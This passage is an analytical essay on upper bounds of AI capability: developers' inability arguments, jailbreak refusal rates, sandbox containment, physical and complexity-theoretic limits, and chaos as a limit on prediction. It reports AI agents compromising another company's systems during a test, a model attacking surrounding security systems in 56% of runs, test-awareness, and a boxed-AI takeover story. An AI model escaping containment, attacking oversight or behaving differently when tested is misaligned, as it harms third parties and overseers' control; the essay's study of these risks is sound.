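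By 1 September OpenAI had evidence that Astra could carry out serious attacks. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. On a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI then designated the model Critical. Two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with strengthened protections. The case for release could therefore not be that Astra was incapable of serious attacks.

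Google used similar wording for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage in which Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for helping with cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

Developers probably made this change because the margin had disappeared. Establishing a defensible upper bound takes a lot of testing, new models arrive every few months, and a mistaken claim of inability could be disastrous. A company that intends to apply the safeguards anyway also loses little by admitting that it cannot exclude the capability. However, the wording is less useful to readers because it covers both a model that very probably has the capability and one that very probably lacks it. thezvi also noted that all the leading companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall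 judgement. He thought this could work in a company that takes safety seriously, but would fail completely in one that only wants to appear to do so.

Developers still make inability arguments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. The company explained that the model still had several of the weaknesses it considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and that these limited how far the model could replace scarce human experts. Naming the weaknesses makes the argument stronger than citing a low score alone, because other people can check whether a new set-up or more training removes them.

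Anthropic made a similar claim about AI research. Its threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own progress, and the system card stated that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had already said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and that it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to investigate that claim. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

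If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1.8 times its original level, just short of the doubling threshold. Applying the same share to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.6 times, which spans the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Timing may explain part of the difference, since METR's evidence ran into October and included unreleased models stronger than any the public had seen. But a doubling is still possible when measures "do not show" one, and given METR's figures, "cannot rule out" would have been more accurate.

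An upper bound depends on how thoroughly somebody searched, so outsiders who cannot see the search have to take the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What a one-sided bound justifies

Let T be the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and let L be the best genuine result testers have observed. If L is at least T, the system has the dangerous capability, and later failures do not change that. If testers have an upper bound U below T, the inability argument holds. Most of the difficult decisions arise when L is below T and nobody has a reliable U. The developer then needs either a reliable upper bound below T or safeguards strong enough for a system that might have the capability.

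Even when L is above T, whether the system causes harm also depends on its safeguards, which developers can change. For instance, cutting off its internet access rules out every plan that needs it.

A claim that safeguards are sufficient is still an upper bound on what the system or its users can do despite them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of at least one working. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that can stop a task.

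In July 2026, one layer of containment failed when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If they fail, the result is useful evidence about those models under the elicitation methods used. The next model may search for ways out differently, so OpenAI has to keep repeating the test.

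OpenAI also built a test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The 3/n formula could turn Astra's zero into an upper bound on how often it would misbehave, but only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. That assumption is doubtful, because thezvi considered Astra already highly aware of being tested.

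### The Capability Caution Principle

People also have to plan for systems that nobody can test because they do not exist yet. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for developing AI, include a Capability Caution Principle for this situation. It says that, because experts do not agree, we should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

Conn (2017) interviewed researchers about the principle in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, written for the Future of Life Institute. She took it to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits until there is concrete evidence of them. That is a much stronger claim than the principle itself, because someone can accept that AI might outperform doctors without assuming that it will be able to do anything at all.

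Yampolskiy defended the stronger version. He told Conn that cryptography researchers prepare for the worst case by default, and that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible, because "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". Stefano Ermon of Stanford also preferred to play it safe, since people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present. Guruduth Banavar of IBM also wanted to avoid assuming limits, but his concern was that they might hold back useful AI.

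The main objection is that an assumption of unlimited ability can justify any restriction. Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the probability of a disaster by q, and the disaster would do damage D. The precaution is worth its cost if

q × D > C.

If the possible damage has no limit, even a tiny probability of it justifies any precaution, so a one in a trillion chance would be enough to justify banning computers. The same assumption makes the benefits of AI unlimited too, so any delay would be an unlimited loss. The argument would support a ban and a race to build the system equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

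One reply to this objection is that unlimited ability does not imply unlimited damage. A system cannot kill more people than exist, so D is finite if only people alive today count. D is far larger if future generations also count, and in that case the objection still largely holds.

A better reply relies on the principle's actual wording. Avoiding a strong assumption about a ceiling means remaining uncertain about it, and people who are uncertain can still use probabilities. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs $100 million and halves the chance of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the delay prevents $250 million of damage on average and is worthwhile, but if the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $25 million and is not. This calculation requires evidence about the probability of an attack, but no assumption that the model's abilities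 have a ceiling.

Cryptography also supports Yampolskiy's argument less than it seems to. In their worst case, cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how the code works and can intercept every message, but for most practical codes they also assume a carefully chosen limit on the attacker's computing power. Without that limit, most of the encryption people use would count as broken.

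Mistaken precautions can also do harm. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle but worried that it would draw attention away from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists who misuse AI. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work at first, including efforts to find and repair security flaws. Too much caution of that kind could leave some systems less secure.

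Developers can limit these drawbacks by saying in advance what would end a restriction. In August 2026 OpenAI paused a large training run until it had new security and safety requirements in place, and restarted it on the 28th. Critics can argue that the requirements were too weak or the pause too short without first agreeing on how capable AI will eventually become.

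## Ceilings from physics, computation and logic

The laws of physics and mathematics apply to every plan, including those nobody has thought of, so they can give upper bounds on what a system could achieve. Testing cannot give such bounds because it does not show what the system would do with better tools, and a list of plans may leave some out. Genewein and colleagues sort the fundamental limits on a superintelligence into six groups: basic physics, the time that real-world processes take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, the computational cost of hard problems, and the limits of logic. Physics, computation and logic allow the most exact statements. Some of these ceilings are very secure, but many are far too high to affect a decision, and others restrict only one method.

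### Speed, energy and memory

Four physical limits apply to any machine that processes information.

| Limit | What it restricts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast a signal can travel | 300,000 km per second |
| Landauer's principle | The least energy that erases one bit | kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast a given mass can process information | mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for 1 kg |
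| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits in a sphere of radius R with energy E | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2), or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits for 1 kg in a radius of 10 cm |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin (300 K is a warm room), m is the mass, h is Planck's constant, ħ is h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

A signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars. A system with half its computers on each planet could not combine the two halves' work in less time than that, so adding hardware does not always make a system faster.

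Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A bit that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the machine must release heat into its surroundings to compensate. Ordinary computers discard information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1, so an output of 0 does not show which of the other three input pairs produced it.

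Bremermann's limit combines the energy contained in matter, E = mc², with a quantum limit on how quickly something with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. The Bekenstein bound came from the study of black holes. A one-kilogram storage device that holds 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits, falls short of the Bekenstein figure in the table by a factor of more than 10^27. Nobody knows how to build anything that comes close to either limit, so neither helps much in estimating what a system could do this century.

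### A one-gigawatt data centre

Landauer's principle is closer to existing technology. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt uses 10^9 joules a second. If it runs at 300 K and spends all its power on erasing bits, it can erase at most

10^9 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second.

To compare this with today's chips, assume that each chip performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the cooling. The data centre then has a million chips, which perform 10^21 operations a second. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chips erase 10^24 bits a second, and the physical limit is about 350,000 times higher. The number of bits per operation is the least certain of these assumptions. With 100 bits the factor would be 3.5 million, and with 10,000 it would be 35,000.

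The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 K it is a hundredth of its value at 300 K. On Earth, cooling a computer to 3 K would not reduce total energy use, because a refrigerator working between those temperatures must use at least 99 joules for every joule of heat it removes. A colder computer could use less energy in deep space, where the surroundings are already at about 3 K.

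Reversible computing is a more basic way around the limit. It uses gates that keep enough information to run backwards, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for a gate that erases nothing. Reversible computers are still experimental, and a practical one would have to erase some bits to correct errors. But because such machines are possible, 3.5 × 10^29 is a ceiling on erasures, and it limits useful computation only for machines that erase bits as they go.

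Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes extending Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as the angular momentum of a particle's spin, and applies the resulting bounds to irreversible steps. The theory is speculative, and he explores whether gravity might arise from the same bounds. He also observes, independently of the theory, that flipping a single bit can trigger a large automated action, so a limit on the energy a system uses for computing does not limit the size of its effects.

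### Trying every key

Physical limits can give a strong ceiling when a task requires a known amount of computation. A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Suppose a computer at 300 K tries them all and erases only one bit for each, which is far fewer than any real computer would. The search would take about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun will give off about 10^44 joules in its lifetime, so the search would need the lifetime output of roughly three trillion Suns.

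Landauer's principle alone does not rule out a brute-force search for a shorter, 128-bit key. Trying all 2^128 keys, again with one erasure each, takes about 10^18 joules, which a 1-gigawatt data centre uses in 31 years. A real computer would need far more energy.

Bremermann's limit does not rule out even the longer search. A computer with the mass of the Earth could in principle process 2^256 bits in under three minutes. The case against the search therefore depends on the energy it would use, and a reversible computer might not need that much.

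The calculation also assumes that the attacker tries every key. A superintelligence might instead find a flaw in the cipher, exploit a carelessly generated key, or steal the key. In one known general shortcut, a sufficiently large quantum computer could find a 256-bit key in about 2^128 steps. The figure of three trillion Suns therefore rules out only exhaustive search by a conventional computer. A ceiling on reading the message requires a separate argument about shortcuts.

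### Hard problems and good answers

Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, is the natural place to look for such an argument. A method that takes n² steps for an input of size n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

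P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check efficiently. For example, it is easy to check that a proposed round trip visits every city on a list and stays within a given distance, but finding such a trip may be very hard. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no efficient method solves every case of the round-trip problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported in December 2026 that the question was still open.

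Even with a proof that every efficient method fails on some inputs, we would know little about most of the problems a superintelligence might face. Those inputs might be strange ones that never come up in practice. The proof would also apply only to exact answers, and people can often make do with a good approximation.

Eurasia Review reports that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his trip could be improved by less than a hundredth of one per cent. In May 2004 they proved that it was the shortest possible, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

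The proof gives an exact ceiling, so no superintelligence can find a shorter trip through those places under the same measure of distance. But a delivery company wants to spend less on fuel, and a superintelligence could help it do that in ways the proof does not cover, such as moving a warehouse or combining two orders.

Chess shows that a proof about perfect play may matter little in practice. Computer scientists have proved that computing perfect play in a version of chess on an n-by-n board takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The proof does not depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP. Programs still beat every human on the ordinary board, because they only need to play better than their opponents. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often perform well with far less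 computation.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Few of the important limits on computing time have been proved, so researchers often derive them from conjectures. In 2026, one of the most widely used conjectures appears to have been disproved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem involves a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position, on or off, for each. A setting of the switches obeys a rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting obeys all the rules. With n switches, there are 2^n settings. The hypothesis says that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, a better method might need fewer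 steps than existing ones, but the number would still grow exponentially with n in the worst case.

Researchers have used the hypothesis to derive speed limits for many other problems. If any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into another kind of puzzle without becoming much bigger, a fast method for that other kind would also solve 3-SAT quickly. No such method exists if the hypothesis is true. Computer scientists call these results lower bounds because they give the least time a problem requires. They therefore also set an upper bound on what a person or machine can solve in a given time.

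On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that one of its AI models had disproved the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own disproof the same day. Both methods take a number of steps of the form

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. It shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms the fraction is 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for 10^100.

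The refutations looked sound by the end of the year. OpenAI had described its manuscripts as "raw research data", but both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, were helping to organise a formal, independent review. Eurasia Review still described the results as claims in December.

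If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, the limits derived from it lose their support but are not necessarily false. Many survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It allows the exponent of the running time to grow a little more slowly than the input length L, but not as slowly as a smaller power of L, such as L^0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it. For a version of 3-SAT that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, the old hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out n^0.49. The paper also discusses which weaker hypotheses to use if this one fails too.

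At least one limit that rested on an assumption did fall. In the Cluster Editing problem, the aim is to add or remove at most k links in a network so that it separates into groups whose members are all linked to one another. Two researchers conjectured that a method exists whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Others then showed that the conjecture must be false if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) reopens the question and presents such a method.

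*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) bases lower bounds on another conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which may be a safer assumption but is still unproved.

None of this gives a practical way to solve 3-SAT faster. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's guaranteed running time beats trying every setting. If C were 3, the puzzle would need more than about 10^126 switches, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. They also worked out the constants in one of OpenAI's proofs. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, that proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for any computer to write down.

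Majdoddin (2026) obtained a similar result for Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Even with his improvements and only one rule per switch, the method would not overtake the best existing ones until about 2^420 rules, which is also around 10^126. The paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but the method would still be unusable if they were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

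The new algorithms also do not help with every hard problem. Fortnow noted that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because converting it to 3-SAT makes the problem much too large. The algorithms do not directly break existing encryption.

The main support for the Exponential Time Hypothesis had been that people had failed to find a faster method, which is weak evidence about what a different searcher might find. People might have refuted the hypothesis eventually, and Williams had publicly doubted it, but AI systems far short of superintelligence did it first. Anyone who sets a ceiling on a superintelligence by assuming that a problem has no shortcut should therefore say whether this has been proved, and for what input sizes.

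### Questions that no program can always answer

Some limits on computation are proven. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose such a program, H, existed. A second program, D, could then take any program as input and use H to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. D would run forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

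No single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to a superintelligence that runs on a computer, however fast the computer is. It may matter little in practice, because some programs are easy to analyse. Anyone can see, for example, that the program "print hello and stop" will stop. A superintelligence might correctly analyse every program that people care about and still fail on contrived ones.

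Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits formal proof. Any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, has true statements about whole numbers that it cannot prove. A superintelligence could add axioms, but the larger system would also have unprovable truths. The theorem also limits human mathematicians who work from a fixed set of axioms, so it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to stop near the human level.

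These results apply to a machine only if a computer program could reproduce everything the machine does. Genewein and colleagues say the assumption that programs can reproduce physical processes is widely, though not universally, accepted. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no program can reproduce. If he were right, the results might not apply to a machine that used such physics.

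### The highest possible intelligence score

AIXI, the idealised agent at the top of Genewein and colleagues' scale, comes with an upper bound on intelligence itself. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × R_μ(π).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, with every computable rule for giving rewards in it. R_μ(π) is the average total reward that agent π earns in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much.

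AIXI starts by treating every computable environment μ as a possible description of the world, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these weights with Bayes' rule as it makes observations. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments, allowing for everything it might do and learn afterwards. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will try an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to bring enough extra reward later.

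AIXI provably has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Real systems must fall short of that score because no computer can run AIXI exactly.

The trouble comes when someone tries to turn a ceiling on the average into a ceiling on one task. Let Υ_max be AIXI's score. Since all the terms in the sum are zero or positive, no single term can exceed the total, which gives

2^(−K(μ)) × R_μ(π) ≤ Υ_max, and so R_μ(π) ≤ 2^(K(μ)) × Υ_max.

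If Υ_max is 0.5 and the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the formula limits the agent's reward in that environment to at most about 5 × 10^300. Rewards cannot exceed 1 by definition, so this bound adds no information. A hospital full of patients would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so the bound would be even weaker there.

A specialist can therefore beat AIXI at one job. Genewein and colleagues allow that a large neural network might do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. As the range of tests widens, AIXI will eventually do better if it has seen the same training data.

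They also report the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. One response is to include only environments that resemble our world. That would make the score more relevant, but someone would have to decide which environments qualify, and many of AIXI's guarantees would no longer hold. The weights also depend on which programming language is used to measure program length. Changing the language multiplies each weight by a bounded factor. Theorists often ignore this factor, but it could change which of two real agents scores higher.

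AIXI is also limited because it is not computable, so it lies outside the set of environments it considers. It cannot represent itself as part of the world or reason about another AIXI. A real system runs on hardware that people can damage or switch off, and its success may depend on protecting that hardware. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment.

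### Room above the human level

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human brains are far below the physical limits and that machines could come much closer to them.

Their clearest example is speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose reproducing the effect of one firing takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another. At a billion operations a second, the machine could reproduce a million firings in a row each second, 10,000 times faster than the neuron. A mind running at that speed would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

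This is a lower bound on what physics permits, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. They say they are not predicting how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their figure also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, although they would be surprised if that took many more than 1,000 sequential steps. A bigger gap in the argument is that, as they acknowledge, the speed-up becomes available only after somebody has worked out how to make a computer do the same kind of thinking.

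The argument is strong against the claim that physical limits must stop intelligence near the human level. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that a superintelligence could achieve any particular result, because extra computation helps far more with some problems than with others.

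A system that closed the 350,000-fold gap between today's chips and Landauer's limit could do 350,000 times as much of any work where the computation needed grows in proportion to the size of the task. But if it had to search every setting of a set of switches, and each extra switch doubled the search, it could handle only 18 more switches in the same time, since 2^18 is about 260,000 and 2^19 is more than 500,000. A better method could give the system a far greater advantage, but physical limits don't show whether one exists.

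Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a small intellectual advantage can become a decisive practical one, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. This is a claim about how contests work, so evidence that brains are slower than transistors does not support it.

Besides ageing and the climate, Genewein and colleagues name simulating a whole human brain as a feat that their list of limits does not settle. On the earlier assumptions, today's chips would give a 1-gigawatt data centre 10^21 operations a second, and Landauer's principle would allow at most about 3.5 × 10^26. If a real-time simulation needed 10^18 operations a second, existing hardware would be fast enough. If it needed 10^24, it would require better hardware, which Landauer's principle would not rule out. If it needed 10^30, no conventional data centre of that size could run it. Nobody knows which case applies, because nobody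 knows how much detail a faithful simulation requires.

People cannot state the problem of ageing as a number of operations. A treatment might be simple once someone knew where to look, or there might be no treatment that stops every cause of ageing. Both possibilities are consistent with all the physical and mathematical limits on the list. If a system had to wait years for the results of clinical trials, that delay would limit its progress long before a shortage of computation did.

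## Ceilings from the unpredictability of the world

A superintelligence with unlimited computing power would still have to base its forecasts on measurements, and every measurement contains some error. Often the error hardly matters. An astronomer who gets a planet's position slightly wrong today will be only slightly wrong about its position next year. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to completely different results. Even if the system's rules involve no chance, nobody can forecast it for long, because nobody can measure its starting point exactly.

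This limits how far ahead any intelligence can forecast such a system. Some people have concluded that it also limits what a superintelligence could achieve, but that is harder to show because many plans do not need a long forecast.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ and errors grow at a rate λ, so that after a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest she can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

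T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

T is the prediction horizon, or how far ahead we can forecast a system before small measurement errors grow too large for the forecast to be useful. λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The formula is approximate because errors grow faster in some states of a system than in others and stop growing once the forecast is no better than a random guess.

Computing power does not appear in the formula. A faster computer can reduce errors of calculation, but it cannot recover what the instruments missed. Better instruments reduce δ, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. If errors double every day and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times her initial one, her horizon is about ten days. Instruments 1,000 times more accurate would add about ten days, and adding ten more would require another thousandfold improvement. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025)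 gives the same formula with an extra constant, and argues that no program can work out its own horizon in every possible environment, for reasons related to the halting problem.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces without losing speed between three disks arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table.

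Suppose two possible paths for the ball run side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and both meet a disk of radius R. The disk is curved, so they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. Over the distance L to the next disk, the gap between them grows to at least 2Ld/R, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. With disks of radius 2 cm that stand 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce.

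Heninger starts with an error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball that should have hit the middle of a disk might miss it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer if we count time in bounces and set λ to ln 5. By this formula, making the launcher 1,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, from about 7.6 at an accuracy of 10^-7 metres to about 11.9 at 10^-10 metres, roughly the width of an atom.

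Heninger treated the size of an atom as a fundamental limit on precision, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring an object's position and velocity exactly at the same time. This seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the principle allows an initial error as small as about 10^-17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, and the forecast horizon rises to about 22 bounces. The atom may still be the better practical limit, since the surfaces of the ball and disks consist of jiggling atoms. But even a ten-millionfold mistake about the achievable precision moves the horizon by only ten bounces. We can therefore be confident that no intelligence could forecast the hundredth bounce, even though we don't know what instruments it might invent.

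Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explained that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader replied that control usually means avoiding difficult situations. Heninger's calculation assumes a simplified table where nobody can touch the ball after launching it, so it does not limit the score of a player who has flippers.

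### Superintelligence and omniscience

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even if exact knowledge of the present would give an exact forecast, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives an approximate forecast only for a limited time. Performance on some tasks therefore has a low ceiling, however much computing power a superintelligence has.

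Intelligence may still be useful for predicting chaotic systems. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next June may know how often it rains in June, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to one kind of takeover story. An AI system shut in a box says something to its guard, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and this starts a chain of events that ends in the system's victory. The argument is a good objection to this story because the system would have no way to identify a sentence that had this effect. That limits V_S, the best result the system could find and carry out. It does not lower V*, the best result in the option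 set, because such a sentence might exist.

The group's more disputed claim is that human brains are partly unpredictable even to a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people, the nerve cells responded the same way to every flash at rates below nine a second. At higher rates the response repeated only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it became chaotic. Errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in a network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in human brains during epileptic seizures. The evidence for normal activity in the whole brain is unclear, because researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings show chaos or some other kind of noise. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024)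 describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists who think chaos could help brains calculate probabilities.

AI Impacts concluded that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Suppose the copy begins with an error one millionth of the tolerable size, so that the error can double about 20 times before it becomes too large. The copy would fail after 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and after 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. One second is therefore a reasonable rough figure for those cases, but nobody knows how well they represent a healthy human brain.

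People can also predict behaviour without predicting each neuron. For example, a woman's colleagues may know that she will catch the 5.40 train home. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable in this way, and claims only that some is not.

Heninger and Johnson suggested that this unpredictability might make people harder to manipulate, because a system could not test its arguments on a perfect simulation of the listener. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that people already manipulate one another very successfully. They do it without such a simulation. A fraudster who emails a million people and deceives one in a thousand gets 1,000 victims without needing to know in advance who they will be. AI Impacts proposed checking how effective the most skilled human brainwashing has been, but had not yet done so. The result would be only a lower bound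 on what a superintelligence could do.

Another commenter replied more generally that a superintelligence asked for a plan could give one that does not rely on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a farmer who cannot forecast next summer's rain can build a reservoir. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that humans live in the same chaotic world and still achieve a great deal. To show that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level, a critic would have to show that people have already found almost all the regularities in the world, and that no plan could avoid or alter the chaotic systems in its way. Heninger and Johnson did not make that case, but anyone who wants to use their argument to rule out a takeover would need to.

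### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best case for studying this kind of ceiling, because meteorologists have been testing one for more than half a century. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), Edward Lorenz estimated the ceiling using a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere in which errors in small motions spread to larger ones. He estimated that forecasters could predict motions the size of a single cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. Meteorologists came to use two weeks as the rough limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

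Lorenz's limit is stricter than the one in the horizon formula. In the formula, each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of time, so sufficiently good instruments could extend the horizon as far as anyone liked. In Lorenz's model, smaller motions also change faster, so each improvement in the instruments adds less time than the last. If the first improvement adds four days, the second two and the third one, the total gain can never exceed eight days, even with an unlimited number of improvements. (These numbers are invented.)

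Real forecasts have improved steadily but have not reached two weeks. Heninger and Johnson put the practical limit at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than the historical average for the date. They guessed that progress had been steady because forecasters were using exponentially more computing power on a problem that got exponentially harder. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested detailed physical models of the atmosphere and also put the practical limit at around ten days. They estimated that reducing the errors in today's starting data tenfold would add at most five days, and they found that a limit remained even with a nearly perfect model and starting data.

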